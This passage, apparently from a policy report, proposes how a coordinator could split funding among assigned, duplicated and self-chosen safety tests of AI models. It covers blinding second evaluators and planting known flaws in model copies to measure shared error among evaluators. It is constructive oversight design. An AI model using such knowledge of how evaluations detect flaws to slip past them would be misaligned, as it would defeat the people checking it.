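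This split is a proposal with no tested precedent. Assigned tests get the most money because a first test usually finds more than a repeat. The duplicates would cover a third of the assigned tests, a larger share than the routine repeats in the pooled fund, because these evaluators work under common priorities and may be more alike. The self-chosen tests guard against a mistake in the coordinator's list, like the one in the guidance on Iraq. Evaluators should not need the coordinator's approval for these tests, but they should report what they did. The exact shares are a matter of judgment, and a coordinator with many untested risks should start with fewer duplicates.

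The second evaluator should receive the question and the same version of the model, but not the first evaluator's prompts, code or results. Once both have submitted their findings, they could exchange logs and look for the cause of any difference. The coordinator could choose eight tests of the most serious risks to duplicate, plus four tests at random, without telling the first evaluator beforehand, so that no evaluator could rely on another to do the careful work. If the developer kept a copy of the model, many duplicates could wait until after release, leaving the 30 days before release for first tests. These later duplicates could not prevent the release, but they could still lead to repairs.

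The coordinator could use the reserve to pay for a direct check on shared error. With a developer's help, it could plant known flaws in copies of a model and ask all three evaluators to look for them. Suppose there were 50 planted flaws and each evaluator missed 20 percent of them. All three would miss the same flaw less than once on average if their errors were independent, but about five times if they had the shared fault. If joint misses were common, the coordinator should pay for different methods or new evaluators before buying more repeats. The check would work only for flaws that somebody had thought to plant, so a good result would not justify cutting the self-chosen tests.
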